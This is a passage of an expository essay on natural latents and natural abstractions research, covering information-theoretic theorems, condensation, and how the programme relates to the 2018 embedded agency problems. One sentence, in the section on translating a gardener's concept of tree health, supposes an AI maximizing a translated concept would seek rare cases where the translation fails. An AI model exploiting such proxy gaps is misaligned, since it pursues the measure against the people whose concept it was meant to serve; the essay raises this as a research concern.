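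The paper's standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos scrambles the molecular details, so distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature. The compromise is much better here than for the coin. A chunk of 10²⁰ molecules fixes the temperature to about one part in ten billion, so the chunks may share around 30 bits of information, and an error of a bit or so is small by comparison.

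Natural latents can also describe a system that changes over time. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which, after some number of steps, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has been thoroughly mixed. The conserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the early and late states. In the two-bit message used earlier to illustrate the Telephone Theorem, the bit that never changes is always redundant between the first state and a later one. Because of the noisy bit, its mediation error is 0.53 bits after one step, but only 0.0001 bits after twenty. Being able to measure how good a summary is at any distance partly answers the 2023 reviewers who complained that Wentworth's theorems applied only at infinite distance.

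### Latents that contain noise

The conditions were weaker before September 2025. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", illustrated the older conditions with a cold bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that someone who has seen either the mirror or the person's skin learns nothing more about the temperature from seeing the other. The temperature could then be a natural latent in the older sense, even though neither observation reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call this a stochastic natural latent.

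*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the deterministic natural latent, which must be something the observations reveal. In the bathroom example, it would be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. This works only if goose pimples appear in about the same range.

The March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* used stochastic latents, and Wentworth and Lorell replaced them in September. This changed most of the theory:

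| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Leaving out any one observable loses no information about the latent | Each observable determines the latent by itself |
| Translation | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latent and some independent noise | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latent |
| Extra assumption | The two agents' latents are related only through the observables | None |
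| Two natural latents of one system | Contain the same information about the observables but may contain different noise | Are the same apart from labels |

The new form of redundancy is much harder to satisfy when there are many observables. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give almost the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll provides very little information about it. The paper solves this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

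The new version is simpler, but it would apply to fewer systems if some had good stochastic natural latents but no good deterministic ones. The noisy copy shows some difference between the two kinds. If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of a hidden random bit, each with a 5.3% chance of error, they disagree 10% of the time, as before. The hidden bit is a perfect mediator, and its two redundancy errors under the older definition add up to 0.34 bits. The best deterministic latent is one of the observables, with a total error of 0.47 bits.

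Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the difference is never very large. In April 2025 they offered a reward for a proof in *$500 Bounty Problem*, and in August they published their own. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result, and rewrote the paper because of it. But Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), report finding a fatal flaw after working through the proof for about 20 hours. One step, which was supposed to increase the errors only slightly, could increase them without limit. The theorems in the September paper don't depend on the conjecture, but for almost a year nobody knew how much less general the new definition was.

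Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In extensive numerical searches over small systems, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Lorell finally proved it in August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of using AI models to write a proof that a computer could check. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for every latent Λ,

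$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\le C\left[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\right]$$

The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the bracket on the right is the total error of the stochastic one. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Further computer-checked proofs, discussed in the comments, soon reduced this to 96 and showed that C can't be lower than about 1.95. Another contributor extended the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number.

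The size of C matters because a constant latent has a total error equal to the information the observables share. With C at 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. If the observables share only half a bit, a constant latent has an error below that bound. The theorem is therefore of little use for pairs that share only a few bits unless the stochastic latent is extremely accurate. If the true value of C is close to 2, as Lorell expects, the theorem will be far more useful.

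A stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must be at least as good a mediator as the stochastic one, is false. In the noisy copy example, a stochastic latent that reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is blank otherwise explains 1% of the shared information, with a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't reveal X₁ at random, so to explain any of the shared information it has to depend on X₁ or X₂ every time, which raises its error to at least 0.47 bits.

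### Carrying concepts into a new theory

In an ontological crisis, Alice can stand for an agent's old model and Bob for its new one. De Blanc's agent, for example, wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the temperature can be determined from either half of the region alone, and it explains everything the halves have in common, it is a natural latent. If a new model makes the same predictions about the halves, and its latents explain everything the halves have in common, those latents must determine the temperature.

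This improves on de Blanc's method, which couldn't guarantee that a good map between the models existed. An agent can also check the conditions in its old model, before it knows what the new one will be like. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to predict which of their concepts will survive in future theories.

The guarantee doesn't cover crises in which the old model made bad predictions. People who discover that there are no ghosts usually change some of their expectations as well as their explanations, so their old and new models make different predictions about the observables. The theorem also proves only that a function recovering the old concept exists, without giving a way to find it.

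For the pointers problem, Alice is the gardener who cares about her tree's health, and Bob is the AI. Health isn't a natural latent if she can see only the colour of the leaves, which, with the numbers used earlier, reduces her uncertainty about health only from 1 bit to 0.6. But suppose a full examination of either the branches or the roots alone would nearly determine whether the tree was healthy. If health also explained everything the branches and roots had in common, it would be approximately a natural latent. If Bob's model fully explained that connection, its latents would then nearly determine health, even if none of them was called health.

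A reader of the paper suggested using this to learn about things people can't see. An AI could examine them, and people could then read the concept they care about from its latents. This would help the gardener, who can't inspect the roots herself. But the reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, perhaps including another person's happiness.

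Even when the conditions hold, the translation may be hard to use. The necessity proof assumes that Bob can use raw observations as his latent. Under the theorem, the tree's health is therefore translatable even if the AI has only an enormous file of measurements from which someone could, in principle, calculate it. The theorem shows that an AI's model contains the information, but not that the AI has the concept. The trees in Wentworth's molecular simulation of a forest posed the same difficulty.

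The errors are also averages, so they give little weight to rare cases. A bound of 0.12 bits on a yes-or-no concept still allows the best translation to be wrong up to 6% of the time. If nobody has dyed a tree's leaves before, both models may assign dyed leaves almost no probability, and a translation that confuses dyed trees with healthy ones would barely increase the error. An AI that chose its actions to maximize the translated concept would have a reason to look for these cases.

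### Predictions that almost agree

Alice and Bob have to make identical predictions, but no two real minds do. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that even a small disagreement between their predictions can be a serious problem.

In one thought experiment, a channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. If the channel works, the output is identical to the input, so the whole message is a natural latent. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works and Bob is nearly certain that it is broken, but each assigns the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The message is a natural latent for Alice with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and the empty latent is a natural latent for Bob with the same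 error. Only about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

Several readers thought this was how concepts should behave. A short paper describing a decisive experiment can change how scientists understand the brain, even though the brain contains far more information than the paper. Someone unsure about the channel would probably also keep a separate set of concepts for each possibility. These are good reasons not to call the example a paradox, but Alice still can't find her concept in Bob's latent, so the theorem fails for agents whose predictions differ in this way.

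Wentworth and Lorell found a partial solution. Each agent builds a new latent by replacing every observable with a random value that is plausible given the others. In the channel example, the new latents still contain very different amounts of information, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the channel. They proved a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of observables increases. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, they studied latents that stay natural across several distributions, to find out what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

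They have also suggested getting around the problem with a version of the theory that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities. A reader objected that this version merely requires the agents to have seen the same data. A fully robust theorem would be valuable because an advanced AI should predict many things better than people do. If small differences in accuracy didn't matter, people's concepts would still translate wherever the AI predicted only slightly better.

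### Agents that never have to learn

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesians with complete probability distributions. It doesn't cover how they learned their models or how much computation the translation takes. Demski's 2019 objection about leaving out learning therefore still applies. One admirer of natural latents hoped for a theorem showing that a limited agent, given enough data and computation, will learn certain parts of its model and keep them as it learns more.

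The two observables have to be independent given Bob's latent only according to Bob's own model, so Bob doesn't need to have found the true causes of anything. But his latents do have to explain all or nearly all of the connections between the observables. Checking this in a neural network would first require deciding which activations to count as latents and which as observables, because the network doesn't come with those labels. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, the reply was that anyone who tried to apply the theorems directly to language models was probably confused about them. The researchers wanted to finish the theory of agency first.

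### When there is no natural latent

Two observables may have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given that shared value. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this condition to results from the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner measured the largest variable that can be calculated with certainty from either observable alone. Aaron Wyner measured the simplest variable that fully explains the dependence between the observables. The information that the observables share always lies between these two quantities.

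For the bit copied with a 10% error rate, they are 0 and 0.87 bits, and the shared information is 0.53 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal, and a little noise can prevent this. Suppose two people have identical copies of a random bit, and someone replaces one copy with a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The information they share falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the amount they can both calculate with certainty falls from 1 bit to 0.

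Every natural latent between noisy observations must therefore be approximate, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how good the approximation can be. It considers two cameras in opposite corners of a room with an elephant in it, and treats each camera's view as a number from a bell curve. If the views have correlation ρ, and the latent leaves as much unexplained as two views with correlation r would share, the redundancy error for at least one camera is no less than

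$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}$$

This counts only what one camera's view adds once the other is known, so a deterministic latent can't do better. The table follows from the formula.

| Correlation between the views | Information they share (bits) | Redundancy error if the latent explains all of it | Smallest error that both conditions can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
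| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The errors grow as the views become more alike and vanish only when the views are identical. But they never exceed half a bit, while the shared information grows without limit. Two observers whose views are highly correlated can therefore share a concept whose errors are small relative to what it explains. At a correlation of 0.5, however, a latent that explains everything has an error larger than the total shared information.

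The half bit also appears when two people each flip the same coin many times to estimate its bias. Combining their results doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, however many flips each person started with. A six-sided die has five independent probabilities to estimate, so combining results adds about 2.5 bits. The die's bias is a good natural latent only when the batches of rolls are long enough to share much more than 2.5 bits of information.

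### Agreeing on what the parts are

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. The 2023 reviewers' objection that redundancy depends on this choice still applies to the new theorems. Wentworth still expects locality to determine most of this choice, partly because any embedded agent's sensors are in particular places.

A reader's example with doughnuts shows why location may not be enough. Three boxes contain the same proportion of large doughnuts. The first two also have the same proportion of chocolate ones, but the third has an unrelated proportion. There is no natural latent across the three whole boxes, because the size proportion doesn't explain the connection between the first two, and their chocolate proportion cannot be learned from the third. There is a natural latent if one looks only at size.

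Another reader suggested searching for ways to split up the observables until a natural latent appears. But almost everything is slightly correlated, so such a search might find a common concept for any random collection of trees, car tyres and philosophy papers. A good method should find the concept of a tree in a thousand trees and no common concept in the random collection. It would need a way to tell useful divisions from arbitrary ones, which the definition of a natural latent doesn't provide.

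### Information that no single part contains

Some information isn't in any one part of a system. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a lamp lights up if they match. Any two of these three observables are independent, but together they determine the third. A redundant latent would have to be a function of each observable separately, and since the observables are independent in pairs, it could only be a constant. A constant doesn't explain how the three are connected, so this system has no natural latent under the September 2025 definition.

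Under the March definition, the natural latent is instead the whole system, which is equally unhelpful because it summarizes nothing. The definition requires only that one can leave out any single observable without losing information about the latent. The complete state of both coins and the lamp meets this condition, because any two of them determine the third. The complete state is also a mediator, since nothing remains to explain once one knows it.

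Information theorists call this kind of information synergy. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) studies how to divide the information that two variables give about a third into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It shows that measures of redundancy based on Gács and Körner's or Wyner's ideas can make some of the parts negative, even when the two variables are independent. Natural latents rest on the same two ideas, so this result suggests that one can't add synergy to the theory simply by defining it as what remains after redundancy is accounted for.

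A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed recording which groups of observables determine each latent, and preferring latents that many small groups determine. For the coins and lamp, the smallest such groups are pairs. The proposal would describe the system more accurately but still pick out the complete state as the latent. The system is simple because of the rule that connects the lamp to the coins. Because that rule always holds, a latent that recorded it would be a constant and would explain none of the connection.

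## Which of the 2018 problems were kept, changed or left out

Natural abstractions researchers stated their problem in five main ways between 2019 and 2025. The table compares each statement with the seven items on the 2018 list. Self-reference has its own row because *Embedded World-Models* discusses it at length, although it is a harder form of realizability and not an eighth item. "Central" means that the statement is mainly about the item, "included" means that it covers part of the item, and "later" means that Wentworth put the item off. A dash means that the statement does not cover the item.

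| 2018 item | 2019 reduction | 2020 pointers problem | 2021 hypothesis | Yearly plans | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Included: one map can fit many worlds | Only a warning that the human's model may be wrong | – | – | Avoided: the agents already predict alike |
| Self-reference | Later, after ordinary maps | – | – | – | – |
| Logical uncertainty | Later, by swapping in a limited form of probability | – | – | – | – |
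| High-level models | Central | Included: people value high-level things | Central | Central | Central |
| Multi-level models | Included: combining several maps | Included: matching two models | Included: summarizing a detailed model | Included: deriving laws, filling in detail | Included: translating between models that agree |
| Ontological crises | Included: translating goals and questions | Central, but between two agents | Background motive | Included: an example in 2023 | Central, if predictions stay the same |
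| Naturalized induction | Included: the agent must find itself on its map | Set aside with a Cartesian boundary | – | – | – |
| Anthropic reasoning | Later, as decision theory | – | – | – | – |

### Models of tables and chairs

*Embedded World-Models* (2018) already groups the three items that appear throughout the table. It introduces high-level models as a consequence of the world being bigger than the agent, then moves directly to multi-level models and ontological crises.

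High-level models have had the most attention. Natural latents give a test of whether a summary holds the right information, and they can also help divide it into parts. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* gives the example of an electronic circuit. To find its separate wires and transistors, one looks for pieces of the overall summary that are natural latents across particular chunks of the circuit.

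But the reason for wanting such models has changed. In 2019 an agent needed a map because it was too small to store its world. In the 2025 plan, even a superintelligence can use only a few quantities, such as energy, to predict a gas. This claim is stronger because it covers observers of any size, but the argument no longer depends on the agent being small. A small agent may also lack room for everything useful and have to choose what to store, a problem the gas example doesn't illustrate.

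Research has made less progress on multi-level models. An engineer who treats a beam as a rigid bar needs to switch to a more detailed model when the beam is about to crack, because the two models then predict different things. The translation theorem doesn't cover that case, because it requires the models to agree. Two of the next steps in the 2025 plan are to find high-level laws from low-level detail and to generate realistic detail from a summary, but neither would give the engineer a way to tell when the rigid-bar model is no longer reliable.

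Of the 2018 problems, ontological crises have seen the clearest progress, because natural latents come with a guarantee that de Blanc's method lacked. But this problem depends least on the agent being embedded, since a Cartesian agent can face it too.

### Agreement before learning

*Embedded World-Models* ends by concluding that embedded agents, which are too small for Bayesian learning, "are non-Bayesian." The main theorem of *Natural Latents*, however, is about two Bayesian agents and assumes that they agree about the observables.

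The theorem doesn't assume realizability. Alice's and Bob's concepts would still translate if both agents were wrong in the same way. But realizability is the usual reason to expect two learners to agree. If an agent gives the true environment some prior probability, its total expected loss relative to the truth is bounded, so its predictions must approach the correct ones. Two such agents will eventually make similar predictions, whatever else they believed at the start.

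Without realizability, nothing guarantees this. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same fair coin. Alice assumes the probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and Bob assumes it is either 1/4 or 3/4. Whenever heads is well ahead, Alice gives the next toss about a 67% chance of landing heads, and Bob gives it about 75%. More tosses don't settle the difference, because neither of them considers the possibility that the coin is fair.

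The 2019 suggestion that a small map might represent a vast class of worlds, including the true one, was a more direct attempt to solve this problem, but the later statements don't develop it.

### What Wentworth put off

Self-reference was a planned part of the 2019 programme. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* divides the work into two levels, and "level 1" includes maps that contain a copy of themselves. Wentworth suggested that such a map could store a pointer to itself, just as a list in a computer program can refer back to its own beginning. The map then doesn't need room for a full copy of itself, but the pointer doesn't solve the problem of people changing their behaviour in response to the map.

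None of the open questions in the 2025 plan concerns self-referential maps. The plan lists only the next steps towards understanding abstraction, so the omission doesn't prove that Wentworth gave up on the rest. The 2023 plan had already scheduled work on self-copying agents for after its hoped-for theorem. But six years after the reduction, the theory of ordinary maps had not produced the standard that was supposed to apply to self-referential maps too. The 2025 results on reflective oracles and self-predicting agents came from other researchers.

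Wentworth had expected to handle logical uncertainty later, using something like logical induction. No one has done this in the theory of natural latents, so an encrypted summary still counts as a perfectly good summary.

Naturalized induction turned into a different question. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant described the difficulty, in Caspar Oesterheld's words, as a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". In 2019 Wentworth still required an agent to find itself on its own map. By January 2025 the related open question was how an observer decides where a thermostat ends and the room begins. A good answer might help an agent find itself, but it could also work for thermostats without explaining how any agent should model itself.

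The omission of anthropic reasoning hardly counts against the programme, since the 2018 survey had done little more than mention it.

### The four tests

The table compares the statements on four points: the question, the assumptions about the agent, the standard of success and the listed items that an answer would solve. These comparisons help to show whether later work continues the 2018 problem.

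| Statement | Question | Agent | Success | Items it would solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 reduction | Which questions can a small map answer? | Smaller than its world, with no fixed boundary | A computable theory from which solutions to embedded agency follow | Nearly all, if the reduction holds |
| 2020 pointers problem | What do a person's latent variables correspond to? | A textbook Bayesian behind a Cartesian boundary | A definition that yields an objective for an AI | Ontological crises |
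| 2021 hypothesis | Do different minds learn the same summaries? | Any mind in the same environment | Experiments, theorems and an abstraction thermometer | High-level models, some of multi-level models |
| Yearly plans | How can people read an AI's concepts and aim its planning at one? | A trained AI, seen from outside | An aligned AI | High-level models, ontological crises |
| Natural latents | When is one agent's latent a function of another's? | Ideal Bayesians who agree on predictions | A guarantee of translation | Ontological crises that leave predictions unchanged |

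Wentworth first changed the assumptions about the agent, in 2020, when he gave his simplified human a Cartesian boundary. In April 2021 he changed the main question from what an agent's map should leave out to what the world makes available to every mind. The standard of success changed most sharply that December, when the goal became an aligned AI, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had declined to tie their problems to particular failures of AI systems.

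Natural latents are closer to the 2018 survey's standard of success than the plans around them are. The survey's goal was understanding rather than programs to run. The natural latents theorem, which is about ideal agents, fits that goal even though it guarantees that a translation exists without giving a method for finding it.

The last column shrinks from nearly everything to one item between 2019 and 2020, but the work itself changed less than this suggests. The 2019 entry is broad because Wentworth expected the other solutions to follow from a theory of abstraction. Without that expectation, his six problems about street maps cover realizability and the same three items that remain in later years. Much of what disappeared after 2019 was work that he expected to follow but that no one had begun.

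### How other people classified the work

Early readers accepted the connection to embedded agency. An alignment research newsletter presented the August 2019 post as an argument for solving abstraction before embedded agency. Its reviewer thought abstraction seemed like a key to those problems, but doubted that anyone could predict the best direction in such a young and entangled subject. In June 2020 the newsletter still introduced Wentworth's definitions of abstraction as probably necessary for understanding embedded agency. A January 2020 review of the field and an August 2022 overview of technical alignment both linked to the August 2019 post, but the links don't show where either survey placed the programme.

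The funding record shows the change more clearly. In November 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund listed a project to "build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency". The fund's *May 2021* report announced $35,000 for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which it called "an empirical claim relevant to AI alignment", and linked to the August 2019 post. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Wentworth wrote the one-sentence 2019 description himself, so the difference partly reflects how he presented his work rather than a new judgement by the fund.

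The latest edition of the shallow review, a survey of technical AI safety research, has a separate heading for *Natural Abstractions*, which it describes as a theory of how concepts are learned, how they structure a system's understanding and how they translate. The stated route to impact is inspecting an AI's concepts or retargeting its search. The entry lists related topics such as the Platonic representation hypothesis and causal abstractions, but not embedded agency. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject.

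However, the outputs in that entry include work by both Scott Garrabrant and Demski, who wrote the 2018 survey. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat co-wrote a paper on causality between levels of abstraction. The outputs also include Eisenstat's own theory of concepts and Demski's exposition of it.

### Condensation

Eisenstat published *Condensation: a theory of concepts* in 2025. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea by analogy to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the information they need in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and they must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up.

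Ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, but one usually has to unpack all of it to find anything. Condensation favors a collection in which each fact is easy to retrieve along with whatever else is relevant. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations should go in their own notebook, tagged for both subjects. Copying them into both subjects' notebooks would waste effort whenever a visitor asked about both.

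Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin flip decides whether a message is about animals or tools, and each of its three words is then picked from two options in that topic, such as cat or dog. The message contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table shows how many bits a clerk must read to learn certain words, and includes a single compressed file for comparison.

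| How the information is stored | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only one arrangement reaches the minimum everywhere, and it is the one that gives the topic a notebook relevant to all three words.

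In the probabilistic version, the answers are variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and each notebook is a latent Y_B, where B is the set of answers it contributes to. For a set of questions A, the cost obeys

$$\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}H(Y_B\mid Y_C\text{ for all }C\supsetneq B)\ \ge\ H(X_A)$$

The left side adds up the information in each relevant notebook that the more widely tagged notebooks don't contain. The right side is the information in the answers. A condensation is perfect when the two sides are equal for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that in any two perfect condensations of the same variables, the notebooks tagged with a given set of tags or a wider one contain the same information. An approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect condensations.

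A natural latent holds only what its observables have in common, while a condensation also records what is private to each observable or shared by only some of them. It can therefore handle the three boxes of doughnuts that had no natural latent across all of them. It can record the proportion of large doughnuts as shared by all three boxes and the proportion of chocolate ones as shared by the first two, as long as the boxes are big enough to reveal these proportions accurately.

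Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show how closely the theories are related. Given an exact natural latent Λ, one can build a perfect condensation by tagging Λ for every question and storing each observable in a notebook of its own. For any set of questions A, the cost is

$$H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in A}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)=H(\Lambda)+H(X_A\mid\Lambda)=H(\Lambda,X_A)=H(X_A)$$

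The first equality follows from mediation and the last from redundancy. Eisenstat's theorem therefore includes, as a special case, the theorem that two natural latents of the same system determine each other. Conversely, any approximate condensation yields natural latents that satisfy the weaker form of redundancy Wentworth and Lorell used until September 2025.

Gillen and Chiang also apply the theory to 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. A model that generates the points one after another can predict them well, but it scores badly on most questions that involve only a few points, because its information about any one point is spread over the points before it. A model with separate latents for the groups, the clusters and their shared shape does much better, though not quite perfectly, because a few points aren't enough to locate a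 cluster's centre exactly.

This is closer to the 2018 idea of multi-level models than a single natural latent is, but condensation also has a problem with levels. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), two people describe a random walk by recording its position at chosen times, first far apart and then closer and closer together. If they choose different times, none of their variables match, yet each person can estimate any of the other's variables fairly well from a few of their own. Eisenstat would like a theorem that covers such cases, where two good descriptions agree without having the same parts.

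Some systems have no good condensation. The two coins and the lamp are an example, because no notebook can be useful for more than one of the three without making some question take more bits to answer. Storing them separately takes three bits, although two would determine all three.

Kirchner tried the score on language models, using a common method called a sparse autoencoder. It describes a network's activity with many features, only a few of them active at a time. On artificial data with seven known concepts, its features came 86% of the way to the ideal score. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, it did better than an older method, principal component analysis, which in turn did better than random directions. But the older method did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder's best features each responded to one word. Four such features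 carry about 0.56 bits about the word, while four coarse features that are each active for a fifth of the words can carry up to 2.9. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters most for comparing minds, which is that two good descriptions find the same concepts.

Condensation resembles a theory for a limited agent in that sorting information into concepts lets an agent think about a few things at a time. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) contrasts this with the picture behind AIXI, which compresses everything together. But condensation puts no limit on storage, which is the opposite of Emmy's situation, and Demski complains that the theory, like many others, ignores limits on computing power. Demski also notes that both condensation and natural latents start from a few variables that the agents already share.

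Neither of Demski's posts connects condensation to embedded agency, nor does Eisenstat's account of what the theory should achieve. Demski suggests using it to interpret trained networks or to design new ones that are easier to interpret. According to Demski, Eisenstat objects that Wentworth's natural latents are too objective, and wants an account of what agents share that does not assume one correct way to represent the world. Condensation's current mathematics doesn't achieve this, because it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

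### Three readings

Wentworth's account supports reading the whole programme as a continuation of the 2018 work. *Abstraction 2020* was explicitly aimed at embedded agency, and the 2022 AXRP interview introduced his work as a plan for "understanding agency via natural abstractions". The 2025 plan still gives confusion about embedded agency as one reason to study natural abstractions. The best evidence is the order of work Wentworth announced in 2019, which left self-reference for later, so several years without work on it would be expected. But a long enough delay would look the same whether he still planned to work on the later problems or had dropped them.

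The case that the problem was replaced rests on who would use the results. The 2018 survey is about how an agent inside the world should form beliefs, while retargeting the search is for developers outside an AI who want to change what it pursues. Developers could learn to do this without knowing how a limited agent should reason about itself, and a complete theory of embedded belief might not help them find a concept in a neural network. The shallow review's entry fits this reading best, since it describes the research entirely in terms of concepts and AI systems, but it contains no argument that one problem replaced another. The reading also doesn't fit all of the mathematics, because the theorem about natural latents applies to any two Bayesian models, including one agent's models before and after an ontological crisis.

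The remaining reading is that Wentworth took the part of the list about tables, chairs and changing theories, and left the part about an agent's knowledge of itself. The rows of the comparison support this directly. Nobody has made the historical claim in quite these terms, but Zarncke's 2026 classification comes closest, because it treats the pointers problem and embedded agency as separate subjects. Condensation adds some support, because someone who co-wrote the 2018 list can now explain a theory of concepts without mentioning embedded agents. But Wentworth also changed the part he took. The crisis is now usually between two minds instead of within one, the minds can be of any size, and the theory applies to what they mean only if they first agree about what they will see.
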